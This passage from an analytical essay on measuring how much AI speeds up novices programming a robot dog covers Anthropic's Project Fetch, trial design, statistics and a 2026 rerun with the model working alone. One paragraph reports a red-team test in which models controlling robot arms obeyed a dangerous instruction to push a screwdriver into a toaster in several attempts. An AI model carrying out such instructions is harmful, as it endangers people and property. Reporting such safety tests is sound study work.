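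A robot trial avoids part of the problem because the organisers set the tasks. METR lists fixed tasks among its options for a redesign, along with shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. A one-day robot trial is already short, but people can still decline to join, or leave when they learn that they are in the control arm. If mostly the weakest control participants leave, the measured uplift will be too small.

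Those who stay may also be poor controls if they are used to working with AI. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who depend on AI are now slower without it than engineers were before language models existed. The essay gives no measurements of this slowdown, but some members of the Project Fetch control team felt that their coding had got worse.

Lost skill would make the measured uplift too large and the absence of enthusiastic AI users would make it too small, but nobody has shown that these errors cancel out. Recruiting people who have never learned to code has a practical advantage for a robot trial, because they have no coding skill to lose.

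### Comparing one kind of AI use with another

Researchers can also give every participant AI and vary something else, such as the model. *Cyborg evals* proposes giving one group the current model and another group the next one. Nobody has to give up AI, so recruitment should be easier. In a robot trial, one group might work with Claude Opus 4.1 and the other with Opus 4.7, using the same interface and the same robot. The trial would measure how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much either helps compared with internet search.

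Another option is to compare people who have a model with the model alone, which shows what the people contribute. In the essay's chess example, people working with chess programs played better than the programs alone from 2005 to 2007, but by 2017 the human partner added nothing. With a robot, a person may still add something, for instance by seeing that a robot dog is facing a wall. Someone also has to set up the test of the model "alone", so researchers would have to decide exactly what that person may do.

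A trial might also give the same model to roboticists and beginners. If the beginners did nearly as well, the model might be making up for their lack of training, or the task might be too easy to separate the groups. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be roboticists, so differences in age, confidence or motivation could explain part of any gap. To find out whether the model had narrowed the gap, they would also need to test roboticists and beginners without the model, and would face the recruitment problem again.

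These designs therefore measure different things from an ordinary uplift trial. They may soon be the only practical choice for studying professional programmers, but a comparison group without AI still seems feasible when the participants are non-experts and the robot is unfamiliar, especially if the group goes without AI for only a day.

### Individuals or teams

Project Fetch had eight participants but only two independent results, because the members of each team shared a robot and its problems. Forty people would produce ten independent results in teams of four, or forty if they worked alone. The 2026 guidelines advise researchers to choose the unit of randomisation according to who can influence whom. Giving a model to only two members of a team of four would make no sense, since all four would end up using the code it wrote.

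Teams have advantages. One person can watch the robot while another types, several people can share an expensive machine, and a company may want to know how AI affects groups. Anthropic noticed that the assisted team's members consulted each other less, which it could not have seen if all eight people had worked alone.

Testing individuals rather than teams is usually better for measuring what a model does for a novice. Each person's result then counts separately, and a skilled teammate cannot hide a beginner's difficulties. Cheaper wheeled robots would let many people work at once, or participants could use the same robot on different days. Pairs would be a reasonable compromise where safety requires someone to stand beside the machine.

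Randomising tasks instead of people, as METR did, gives more comparisons per person and suits separate software tasks. It would work badly for the steps of a robot project, because a participant who connects to the camera with a model's help still has the connection when the next task forbids AI.

Participants can also affect each other through shared equipment. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a biologist who contaminates a laboratory hood and spoils the next person's samples. In a robot trial, someone might change the network settings or damage one of the robot's legs. The organisers should restore the robot to the same condition before every session, and spread both groups' sessions across the schedule so that wear affects them equally.

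### Keeping the arms comparable

During the trial, the organisers have to stop the control arm from using AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in a drug trial, where participants cannot easily get the drug. Anyone with a phone can photograph an error message and send it to a chatbot. The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to using AI without a penalty. A one-day robot trial could also collect phones at the door. Cash bonuses encourage people to try hard but also give those in the control arm a reason to cheat.

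AI can also affect the control arm indirectly. In Project Fetch, the control team could see the other team's robot dog moving while its own did nothing. According to the guidelines, control participants may become discouraged and make less effort, which inflates the measured uplift, or they may work harder to prove they can manage without AI, which lowers it. Separate rooms would help, and promising the control arm access to the model afterwards might too.

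Expectations are harder to control, because participants know whether they are using a chatbot. Someone who believes that AI makes robotics easy may persist longer. Researchers can at least hide from the graders which participants had AI help. In a robot trial, a grader could judge a silent video of the robot that doesn't show the laptop or the people. Judging the code fairly would be harder, since its length and style might reveal who had a model.

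The model may also change during the study. One interviewee found that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name was the same, and warned that a three-month study might compare different systems without the researchers realising it. To prevent this, the developer should provide a fixed version for the whole study. Updates are unlikely to affect a trial in which everyone works on the same day, but the risk is much greater when a hundred people share one robot over several months. Organisers of such a trial should also stop the robot's own software from updating.

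### Reporting a trial so that others can use it

Published results often lack basic details. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers may not report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex. For sensitive work, the proposed remedy is to publish a limited account, give trusted reviewers a fuller one, and have an advisory board help decide what is safe to release. A trial about fetching a ball involves little sensitive information, so its organisers could publish the instructions, code and videos.

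STREAM provides a partial checklist. Its 28 scored criteria apply only to benchmarks, but an appendix offers provisional advice on human uplift studies in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report:

- how they chose and designed the task, and whether they consulted experts in the subject;
- how they recruited participants, what background those participants had, and what a sample of that size can show;
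- what they did to keep participants to the rules, and any notable violations;
- which models the assisted arm used, with what safeguards and tools, and how much AI experience and training participants had.

All of this applies to robots almost unchanged. The 2026 guidelines also cover how to design and analyse a trial. They recommend registering a plan before collecting data, with one main outcome and an explanation of how the model is supposed to help. The main analysis should keep all participants in their assigned arm, even those who ignored the model. For new claims about AI, the guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. They also recommend disclosing any support from a company whose product is being tested, which matters for Project Fetch because Anthropic designed, ran and scored that trial of its own model.

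These requirements are demanding, and the guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that following them produces better research. The guidelines' template for stating a result is useful even for a small trial. It requires the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period, and the size of the effect with a confidence interval. Project Fetch can supply all of these except the confidence interval, because it had only one team per arm, which is too few to estimate how much teams normally differ.

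That statement should also include the date and the exact model. One of the practitioners pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now, whereas safety decisions often depend on how well they will use the same model after years of practice. Another noted that researchers cannot simply rerun a trial on a new model, as they can with a benchmark, because they need new participants. The old control results also go out of date as search engines change and people learn more about AI. Researchers could reuse the Project Fetch tasks to compare a future model with internet search, but for a fair comparison they would need a new control arm as well as a new assisted one.

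## Scoring success and calculating the uplift

The size of an uplift also depends on what the organisers count as success. In Project Fetch, the assisted team was twice as fast by one score and completed one more task by another, but both teams failed if only the autonomous fetch counts. The table compares seven possible scores.

| Score | Project Fetch, with and without Claude | What the score leaves out |
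|---|---|---|
| Completing the whole project | Neither team | How close each team came |
| Number of sub-tasks | 7 of 8 and 6 of 8 | Differences in difficulty |
| Time to completion | 181 and 361 minutes on four tasks | Unfinished tasks and quality |
| Quality of the product | Live video and occasional stills | Speed and cost |
| Person-hours | No figure | How soon the result is ready |
| Lines of code | 10,309 and 1,136 | Whether the code was needed |
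| Understanding afterwards | Participants' guesses only | Whether the robot works |

Completion is the hardest score to dispute because it depends only on whether the robot dog brings back the ball. But a team whose dog reaches the ball without bringing it back scores zero, the same as a team that never connected to its dog. Counting completed sub-tasks captures some of this difference but gives every sub-task the same weight. Steering the dog with its maker's controller counted as much as detecting the ball, although nobody used Claude for the steering. Organisers can give harder sub-tasks more weight, but they should set the weights before the trial, because weights chosen afterwards could favour either team.

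Time distinguishes between teams that finish the same tasks, but it can reward poor work, such as the control team's quick but clumsy steering program. Researchers can define the standard in advance, for instance by requiring live video for the operator, or they can also time a stranger fetching the ball with each team's program. The 2026 guidelines also warn that a model can improve a person's speed without improving their skill. This matters if the trial is about learning, but much less if the aim is a working robot.

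Elapsed time is different from labour. If one person connects a sensor in four hours and a group of four does it in one, the group is four times as fast, but the labour is four person-hours in both cases. AI agents, which work through many steps without waiting for instructions, make labour harder to count. Some developers told METR that they struggled to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running.

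Code volume is the weakest of these scores, because longer code can do the same job as shorter code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, developers wrote 47% more code, relative to the forecast length of the task, when they could use AI, although the tasks took longer. The increase in code was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Counting pull requests, the changes that developers submit for review, has a similar flaw, because people can split the same work into smaller pieces.

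To measure understanding, organisers could take the model away the next day and ask each participant to adapt the program to a ball of a different colour. This would test the guess that the control team had learned more about the robot's software.

Measuring speed can also overstate the benefit when AI changes what people choose to do. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, separately from how much faster they worked. The Project Fetch controller that took instructions in ordinary language may be an example of such overstatement. Claude may have saved many hours on it, but the team would probably not have built it without Claude.

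### The published totals

On the four tasks that both teams finished, the ratio of the times is:

361 minutes ÷ 181 minutes = 1.99

A ratio of totals gives long tasks the most influence. Suppose one task takes 200 minutes without a model and 40 with it, and another takes 20 without and 40 with. The ratio of the totals is 220/80, or 2.75. The speedups on the two tasks are 5 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is about 1.6. Both averages are legitimate. The ratio of totals measures how much the model reduced total time, while the geometric mean measures its effect on a typical task. In Project Fetch, the connection tasks dominate the total.

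The uplift in completion is 7/8 − 6/8, or one task in eight. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would arise if the 13 completed and three unfinished results were divided between the teams at random. The two-sided p-value is 1.0, the highest possible, because three unfinished results cannot split more evenly than one and two. Even if the assisted team had completed all eight tasks and the control team only four, the p-value would have been 0.08.

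The test is only an illustration, because it treats the 16 results as independent although most of the tasks depend on the connection. Eight tasks give almost no information about a difference this small, so a p-value of 1.0 doesn't mean that Claude had no effect.

### Unfinished tasks

The ratio of 2.0 excludes ball detection, which took the assisted team 83 minutes and the control team never completed. Comparing only tasks that both teams finished is a problem in general, because it leaves out any task on which the model makes the difference between success and failure.

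The control team's time for detecting the ball is censored, which means that the researchers know only that it exceeds some value. If the team would have needed *c* minutes, the ratio over five tasks would be:

(361 + c) ÷ (181 + 83)

The ratio is still 2.0 if *c* is 166 minutes and rises to 2.5 if *c* is five hours. Leaving out ball detection therefore understates the speed-up only if the control team would have needed more than twice as long as the assisted team to do it. That is plausible, but nobody measured it.

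In a larger trial, dropping people who don't finish also undoes the similarity between arms that randomisation created. If only the best third of the control arm connects to the robot but nearly all of the assisted arm does, comparing finishers means comparing the strongest control participants with assisted participants of every ability.

Suppose four of five control participants take 60, 90, 120 and 150 minutes, and the fifth is still working when the session ends at 180. Dropping the fifth gives a mean of 105 minutes. Recording that person's time as 180 gives a mean of 120, which is still too low. The median is 120 minutes however long the fifth person would have taken, so it is safe to report as long as more than half of each arm finishes.

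Survival analysis uses all five results. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive. Someone who finishes at time *t* contributes the probability density of finishing at *t*, and someone who runs out of time at *c* contributes the probability of taking longer than *c*. The researchers running the trial find the distribution of times that best fits both kinds of result. The method needs a recorded start time for every attempt, including unsuccessful ones.

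Both teams' times for the autonomous fetch, the last task in Project Fetch, are censored, so the times alone don't show which team would have finished first.

### Hints and parallel work

The organisers' hint affected the control team's recorded connection time, so it would be better to treat the unaided time as censored at the moment of the hint. If the hint came after three hours, the record should be "more than three hours", even if the camera worked ten minutes later.

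Parallel work also distorts the times. If the clock for each task ran from start to finish, the control team's total of 361 minutes counts some minutes twice, once for the member who kept working on the lidar and once for whatever the rest of the team was doing. If researchers logged who worked on what, they could report both elapsed time and person-hours.

The hint probably makes the ratio of 2.0 too small, and double counting may make it too large. The ratio accurately describes the recorded times, but it is a poor estimate of how much time Claude saves.

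### One team in each arm

Even perfect timing would leave a bigger problem. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the gap between the teams is ln(361/181) = 0.69. It has two parts:

0.69 = effect of the model + difference between the teams

The second term is how much the teams would have differed if both had worked under the same conditions. One equation can't determine both terms. With only one team in each arm, researchers can't see how much teams vary under the same conditions, so they can't judge whether 0.69 is unusual. They would need several teams in each arm to do that.

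Suppose σ, the standard deviation of log completion times among teams working under the same conditions, is 0.6. About two-thirds of teams would then take between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as a typical team, and the times of two teams with identical tools would differ by a factor of two or more about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's effect would run from making a team about ten times as fast to making it less than half as fast.

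A randomisation test needs no assumption about σ. It counts how many of the possible random assignments would have given a result at least as favourable to the model as the real one. With *k* teams in each arm, there are C(2k, k) ways to choose which *k* of the 2*k* teams get the model, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/C(2k, k).

| Teams per arm | People, in teams of four | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
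|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 32 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 40 | 252 | 0.004 |

With one team per arm, the better team had a 50% chance of getting Claude even if Claude made no difference, so no result could have given a p-value below 0.5. With three teams per arm, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, which requires every assisted team to beat every control team. Getting below the 0.005 threshold that the 2026 guidelines recommend for new claims takes at least five teams per arm, or six if the test is two-sided.

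Project Fetch did no better than this, although Anthropic assigned eight individuals and there are 70 ways to divide eight people into an assisted four and a control four. Even if we assume Claude made no difference, we know the results for only two of those divisions, the actual one and the same two teams with Claude on the other side. The other 68 would have created teams that never existed, so nobody knows how quickly those teams would have worked.

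### How many teams would be enough

Reaching a small p-value in the best possible case is a low standard. A trial should have a good chance of detecting an effect of realistic size. For a comparison of two arms, the usual approximation is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² ÷ δ²

Here *n* is the number of teams per arm and δ is the effect the trial should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a twofold speed-up, δ is ln 2, or 0.69. With σ at 0.6:

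n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 11.8

That means 12 teams per arm, or 96 people in teams of four. This number depends heavily on σ, which can't be estimated from Project Fetch. If σ were 0.4, six teams per arm would be enough, and if it were 0.9, the trial would need 27 per arm. The stricter threshold of 0.005 raises the original 12 teams per arm to 20. A pilot with a few teams all working under the same conditions would give at least a rough value for σ.

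Smaller effects take many more participants to detect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to δ². Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested 96 Google software engineers individually on a complex programming task. They estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, and described their confidence interval as large. On the log scale, that effect is about a third of a twofold speed-up, so detecting it with the same reliability would take nearly nine times as many participants as detecting a twofold speed-up.

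These numbers are why organisations run small hardware trials, and some researchers prefer to treat them as careful description. But a causal comparison needs a second team, and describing a trial carefully doesn't provide one.

### Why a longer transcript does not help

Anthropic reported one very small p-value, 0.0017, for the control team's more negative language. It compared the conversations with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the observations and checks whether one group's ranks tend to be higher. The test assumes that the observations are independent, but stretches of one team's conversation are related, since people who can't connect to their robot are likely to keep complaining until they can.

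Suppose the researchers divide each team's transcript into *m* segments. If σ_team is the standard deviation between teams and σ_segment the standard deviation between segments of one team's talk, the variance of the difference between the two averages is roughly:

2(σ_team² + σ_segment² ÷ m)

More segments shrink the second part but not the first, and even the second shrinks more slowly than the formula implies because neighbouring segments are correlated. The p-value supports a claim only about these two conversations. With enough recordings, researchers could be certain that the two teams spoke differently that day and still not know whether Claude was the reason. Cutting each robot's sensor log or each team's code into pieces would have the same limitation.

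### Several tasks for each person

A trial needs fewer people if each person works both with and without AI. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used this design for tasks related to CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents run the published code of a scientific paper to reproduce its results. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, ten in machine learning and ten in the social sciences. Each person worked on ten papers, five with an AI agent and five with ordinary web search. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without.

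This made 50 sessions. The researchers randomised the pairing of people and papers and the use of the agent, within the limits that kept the design balanced, and also randomised the order of each person's tasks. Their statistical model was:

log(duration) = constant + effect of condition + paper + person + error

The "paper" and "person" terms account for some papers being harder and some people faster, leaving mostly the difference between working with the agent and without it. The coefficient for working without it was 0.7485, with a standard error of 0.0919 and a p-value of 0.00176. Since e^0.7485 is 2.11, sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long. The 95% confidence interval implied by these figures is about 1.6 to 2.8.

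The study had fewer participants than Project Fetch but found almost the same speed-up, and here the researchers also measured the uncertainty. The fifty sessions can count as separate pieces of evidence, unlike fifty transcript segments, because the researchers decided anew for each session whether the participant could use the agent. People worked both with and without the agent, so differences in their speed largely cancel out.

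Testing each person both with and without the model can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Suppose individuals vary as much as the teams in the earlier example and half of that variance comes from lasting differences between people. If each person does one task in one condition, the formula for a twofold speed-up gives a sample of 24 people. If each does one task with the model and a similar one without it, the corresponding formula gives about six, plus a few more to correct for the small sample.

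Some of the study's times were also censored, because sessions ended after three hours. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached that limit, compared with none of the 25 with it. Nadgir and colleagues counted those five as three hours and did not model the censoring, so they consider their estimate conservative.

Other limits are harder to correct. The five participants were among the paper's authors, had master's degrees in data science and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations could have influenced their speed. A sample of five also gives little information about how much the benefit varies from person to person. The only reference answers were the values in the original papers, which were not independently verified, and the study did not measure what participants learned about the code. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a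 person started it, so the speed-up is largely the difference between a person working alone and an agent working alone.

Even so, the tasks resemble the hardest part of Project Fetch. In all 25 assisted sessions, participants thought the agent had helped them set up the software, and connecting to a robot involves similar problems with software versions and incomplete instructions. A robot trial could copy the design by using a different small machine in each session, so that a connection made with the model's help would be of no use in the next one. Participants would still learn general lessons from one machine to the next, so the order should be random.

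### Why participants' estimates are not a score

METR's 2025 trial is the best evidence against measuring uplift by asking participants how much time the model saved them, though doing so would spare organisers most of this work. The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, but they estimated afterwards that it had cut their times by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

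METR analysed the times on a log scale, as Nadgir and colleagues did. It adjusted for each developer's forecast, recorded before the random assignment, of how long the task would take without AI. The tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, so the adjustment reduced the slowdown from 34% in the unadjusted averages to 19%. A robot trial could collect similar forecasts from an engineer for each machine.

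The developers also reported the working times used to calculate the result, but noting how long a task took is easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. METR checked the reported times against screen recordings. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% using the reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without), and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. They could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they misjudged its overall effect. The recordings suggest why. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. People may notice the typing they avoid more than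 the time they spend reviewing.

Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor from the trial, after the trial ended. Participants' opinions may therefore be good evidence of how tiring or pleasant the work was, which completion times don't measure.

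## The 2026 rerun: the model without a human team

In June 2026, Anthropic published a second test with the robot dog, this one without human participants. Claude Opus 4.7, released that April, worked through most of the Project Fetch tasks by itself. It needed about ten minutes for four tasks that had taken one human team three hours and the other six. Running the model alone avoided the hints and parallel work that complicate the teams' times, but it also meant the rerun did not measure uplift.

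### How the rerun worked

Opus 4.7 ran in Claude Code on a laptop, where it could write programs, run them and read the results. Anthropic set the model's effort to maximum and used "adaptive thinking", a setting that lets the model vary how long it reasons before acting.

A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot and entered the opening prompt. After that, the researcher only approved commands and each move to the next task. Anthropic ran three trials, timed every task and judged the quality of the results without numerical scores.

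The rerun covered six of the original eight tasks, from connecting to the camera to the autonomous fetch. Opus 4.7 skipped stage one because it could not hold the manufacturer's controller. Anthropic also did not time anyone fetching the ball with the model's steering program, though it confirmed that the program worked.

Opus 4.1 had failed to connect to the robot when Anthropic tested it alone in 2025. Anthropic does not say how many attempts that model had, or whether it ran with the same settings. The improvement since then may therefore be partly due to changes in Claude Code as well as to the newer model.

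Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's most advanced model outside the Mythos class when it ran the test. Anthropic says in a footnote that it also made preliminary attempts with Claude Mythos Preview, but that the experiment's set-up and the way it was running that model ruled out a like-for-like comparison. The published times may not be the best that Anthropic's models could have achieved.

### Minutes instead of hours

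| Measure | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Opus 4.1, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the four tasks both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time on those four plus ball detection | Not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four tasks, Opus 4.7 was 18.9 times as fast as the assisted team and 37.7 times as fast as the control team. With ball detection included, it was about 22 times as fast as the assisted team. Anthropic says the model was at least ten times faster on each of the five tasks, so the totals are not explained by a single easy step.

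Subtracting one total from the other gives about two and a half minutes for ball detection, roughly 33 times as fast as the assisted team's 83 minutes. The model still made its clearest mistake on this task, defaulting to an outdated object-detection algorithm that it then had to work around. Anthropic thinks this probably explains why one of the three ball-detection trials took substantially longer than the others.

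Opus 4.7 did much better than the human teams at connecting to the sensors. The teams had struggled to choose between several methods, whereas Opus 4.7 quickly identified the best one, and much of its code worked on the first attempt. This helps explain why it wrote only about a tenth as much code as the assisted team, which had tried several approaches at once.

The comparison with the control team is less striking, because that team wrote only 91 lines more than Opus 4.7. Still, the model's shorter code included a working ball detector, which the control team never had. InternetUA's *Claude перевершив людей у керуванні робопсом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mistakenly applies the tenfold difference to both human teams.

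Anthropic reports little variation between the trials "in absolute terms" and calls the model quite reliable on the tasks it can do. Because the tasks are so short, a difference of a few minutes can still be large in relative terms. For example, a trial that took four minutes instead of two would have taken twice as long.

Three trials are also too few to establish a success rate. If the trials are independent, a model that succeeds with probability *p* succeeds three times in a row with probability *p*³, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 0.37. Three successes out of three are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that fails more often than it succeeds. The real rate is probably much higher, since the model repeated several different tasks without trouble, but showing in the same way that it is above 95% would take about 60 consecutive successes.

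Anthropic attributes this progress to general scaling, meaning the growth of models and their training as a whole, rather than to a concerted effort to make Claude better at robotics. If that is right, skill with hardware may keep improving even if no developer aims for it. The rerun can't confirm the explanation because it compared finished models and did not vary how Anthropic trained them.

### The ball again

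Opus 4.7 failed at the same point as the assisted team. It could line the dog up behind the ball to knock the ball toward the starting point, but it controlled the pushes poorly and did not bring the ball back.

The people in Project Fetch had managed this only by steering the dog themselves, so the difference is partly between steering and programming, not only between people and AI. Anthropic does not make clear whether Opus 4.7 steered the dog command by command or let a finished program control it. Delays between commands could have caused the failure if Opus 4.7 was steering, and a poor prediction of the ball's movement could have caused it if a program was in control.

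An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did program an autonomous fetch, and the company thinks current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and scaffolding (software built around a model to give it tools or organise its work). Anthropic doesn't say how long Opus 4.7 had for the task, so it's unclear whether the model would have needed a few more minutes or a few more days.

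Claude later succeeded at a slower kind of physical adjustment. In August 2026, Anthropic offered a first group of laboratories and manufacturers the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets AI agents operate equipment. During testing, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood how the adjustments affected the beam. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser without further reasoning. The beach ball task requires the same loop of acting, looking and correcting, but a rolling ball, unlike the laser, keeps moving while the model thinks.

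Contact with objects has remained difficult for newer models. ČT24's Czech news report *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* describes a test of whether models controlling real robot arms would refuse dangerous instructions. One instruction was to push a screwdriver into a toaster. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed this in 6 of 20 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 7 of 20. In the other attempts, the robot tried and failed.

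Other evidence suggests rapid progress. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two reports from that year in which Astra handled objects better than the leading models built specifically for robots. In the paper's own simulations, though, recent Claude models often failed to understand the robot's surroundings. The beach-ball failure of June 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what every later model can do, but it was not an isolated weakness.

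### A test of autonomy

The rerun tested the model working alone, so it had no assisted arm and no new control arm. The figure of 37.7 is the time four people with internet search took in 2025 divided by the time the model took alone in 2026. It does not estimate how much faster a person would be with Opus 4.7.

The human times still come from only one team of each kind. This was a serious problem for the twofold difference in Project Fetch, but it matters much less here because chance differences between teams are unlikely to explain a gap this large. On the logarithmic scale, a ratio of 18.9 is a difference of 2.9. If the log times of comparable teams had a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the earlier illustration, the model would be almost five standard deviations faster than the assisted team. With a standard deviation of 0.9, it would still be more than three standard deviations faster.

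The choice of human comparison matters more. The teams had never used the robot, whereas an engineer who used it every week might connect in a few minutes. Anthropic does not report how long its more experienced researcher took on any of the tasks, so the rerun shows how Opus 4.7 compares with beginners but not with a specialist.

The human teams also used more labour than the elapsed times show. Four people put in about 12 person-hours over 181 minutes and about 24 over 361 minutes. These are upper limits because team members sometimes worked on separate tasks. The rerun took about ten minutes of one researcher's attention, plus the cost of running the model, which Anthropic does not give. Measured by labour, the model's advantage could be up to four times as large as the published ratios.

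The researcher's role was small but possibly important. By plugging in the laptop, the researcher chose a cable connection, and deciding how to connect had been the control team's main obstacle. Anthropic has not published the opening prompt, and a prompt that names the robot and describes each task precisely gives a model more information than a beginner might think to include.

A novice with Opus 4.7 might not be as fast as the model alone. Anthropic argues that it is "even more true now than before" that AI helps non-experts, because people can leave the programming to the model and start using the robot sooner. This is plausible, since a beginner who copied the researcher's actions would presumably get similar results, and could then steer the dog by hand, which people do better than the model. But a beginner might also approve a harmful command, interrupt a method that was working or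 get stuck installing Claude Code. Only a trial with beginners would show how often these things happen.

### What the model may have known already

Opus 4.7 may have been trained on Anthropic's account of Project Fetch, which was not available to Opus 4.1. Anthropic published the account on 12 November 2025, and its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of Opus 4.7's training data. Anthropic does not say whether that data included the account.

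Reading the account would probably not have helped a later model much. Anthropic mentioned that the control team had rejected the easiest way to connect, but did not name the method or include any code. The most useful detail may have been the warning about a green ball on green grass.

Other material about the robot is a more likely source of help. The Unitree Go2 is a commercial product, and its users publish instructions and code. Opus 4.1 had presumably seen some of this too, but a later model could have learned from newer and more accurate examples. This knowledge is a legitimate advantage if the question is whether Claude can program a Go2, but it makes the result weaker evidence for Anthropic's 2025 forecast that models would soon be able to work with "previously unknown pieces of hardware". To test that forecast, researchers could use a robot that went on sale after the model's training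 data ended, or change the names and formats of the Go2's commands.

Manufacturers could also make prior knowledge less important. Under the Model Hardware Standard, each device has a file that describes what it can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Anthropic claims that this cuts the time needed to connect laboratory equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. A model with such a file would not have to choose between conflicting online instructions.

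### Does uplift come before autonomy?

Anthropic sees the two tests as part of a pattern in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work alone. The company says it has already observed this sequence in cybersecurity. If the pattern is general, an uplift trial is an early warning, because models may do the same tasks without novices a year later.

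Part of this is true almost by definition. If a model can do a task alone, a person can usually benefit by handing the task over. Models should therefore be able to help with a task no later than they can do it alone. The pattern is informative only if it indicates which tasks models will take over, or how soon.

The six tasks in the rerun allow a rough check of the first possibility.

| Task | Effect of Opus 4.1 on a team, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
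|---|---|---|
| Connect to the camera | Faster | Done |
| Connect to the lidar | Faster | Done |
| Write a steering program | Slower, with a better program | Done |
| Track the dog's position | Slower | Done |
| Detect the ball | Only the assisted team finished | Done |
| Fetch the ball autonomously | Neither team finished, but the assisted team came closer | Not done |

The two connection tasks and ball detection fit the pattern of uplift coming before autonomy well. But Opus 4.7 also completed the two tasks on which the assisted team had been slower, so measured by speed, uplift did not come first on those two. Because each arm had one team, the slower times may reflect the team's decisions more than the model's ability.

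Opus 4.7 finished the five tasks that at least one human team had finished in 2025 and failed at the one that neither team had finished. A simpler rule, based only on whether either team had succeeded, would therefore have predicted all six outcomes. Six tasks are too few to establish that rule, but its fit shows that the measured uplift added little to a prediction based on how difficult people had found each task.

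The evidence that Opus 4.1 could not work alone is also limited to the connection step. The model got stuck there, so Anthropic learned nothing about how it would have done on the later tasks with a working connection. It might have been able to write a steering program or detect a ball in 2025. The two tests therefore show a change from failure to success only for connecting.

Neither test examined the middle stage, in which people help models. Anthropic did not separate the assisted team's contribution from Claude's in 2025, and the rerun had no human partners. Anthropic's work on laboratory equipment supports the idea that such a stage exists. When protein samples foamed and caused errors, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognise a physical fault instead of a software bug. To show that this stage comes second, researchers would have to test successive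 models on the same task, both alone and with a human partner.

The final stage has the best support, at least for five short tasks on one robot. Fetching the ball is the exception. In 2025 the assisted team came closer to doing it than the control team, which might have suggested that a model would soon manage it alone, but the next year's model still could not. This does not refute the pattern, because Anthropic never said how long each stage would last, but without a time limit almost no failure could refute it.

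The change was fast for the tasks that the model did take over. Opus 4.7 came out about eight months after the original trial and five months after Anthropic published the results in November 2025, so readers had little time to prepare for a model that could do most of the work alone.

When Anthropic first posted the rerun on 18 June, it misdated the original trial to August 2024. It corrected the year to 2025 the same day, but InternetUA repeated the error two days later. The wrong date lengthens the gap between the trial and the rerun's publication from ten months to 22, which makes progress look less than half as fast. The trial could not have taken place in 2024 because it came after the debut of Claude Code in 2025.

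It is uncertain whether the same speed will continue with harder physical work. Anthropic compares an off-the-shelf robot to the simple text-editing commands that coding models used before they began to build their own software tools. In the same way, models that now use existing robots might later write specialised control software for them or design new machines. The company acknowledges that there may be substantial barriers, one of which is that physical practice is slow. A model can run and correct a piece of code hundreds of times in an afternoon, but after each failed push someone may have to put the ball back. In its account of the 2025 trial, Anthropic listed this slowness among the main reasons it could not predict a timeline.

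The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the autonomous fetch with newer models. Anthropic says it is watching for a model that can do this as quickly and reliably as the other tasks, but it does not appear to have published another rerun by early December 2026. Its next test of this kind, *Project Pilot*, used a flying drone instead of the robot dog.

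## Simulated tests of models that program robots and drones

Project Pilot included flights with a real drone, but Anthropic and its partner, the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, compared models mainly in simulation. A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and its surroundings would respond to each command and produces the images and measurements that the robot's sensors would record.

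Simulated tests are easy to repeat. Berman and colleagues compared 12 language models on several kinds of robot and ran 35 trials for most combinations of model and task. If each trial took ten minutes on a real robot, including putting everything back in place, testing all 12 models on a single task would take 70 hours. Simulated robots also don't wear out or hurt anyone, and every model is tested under the same conditions.

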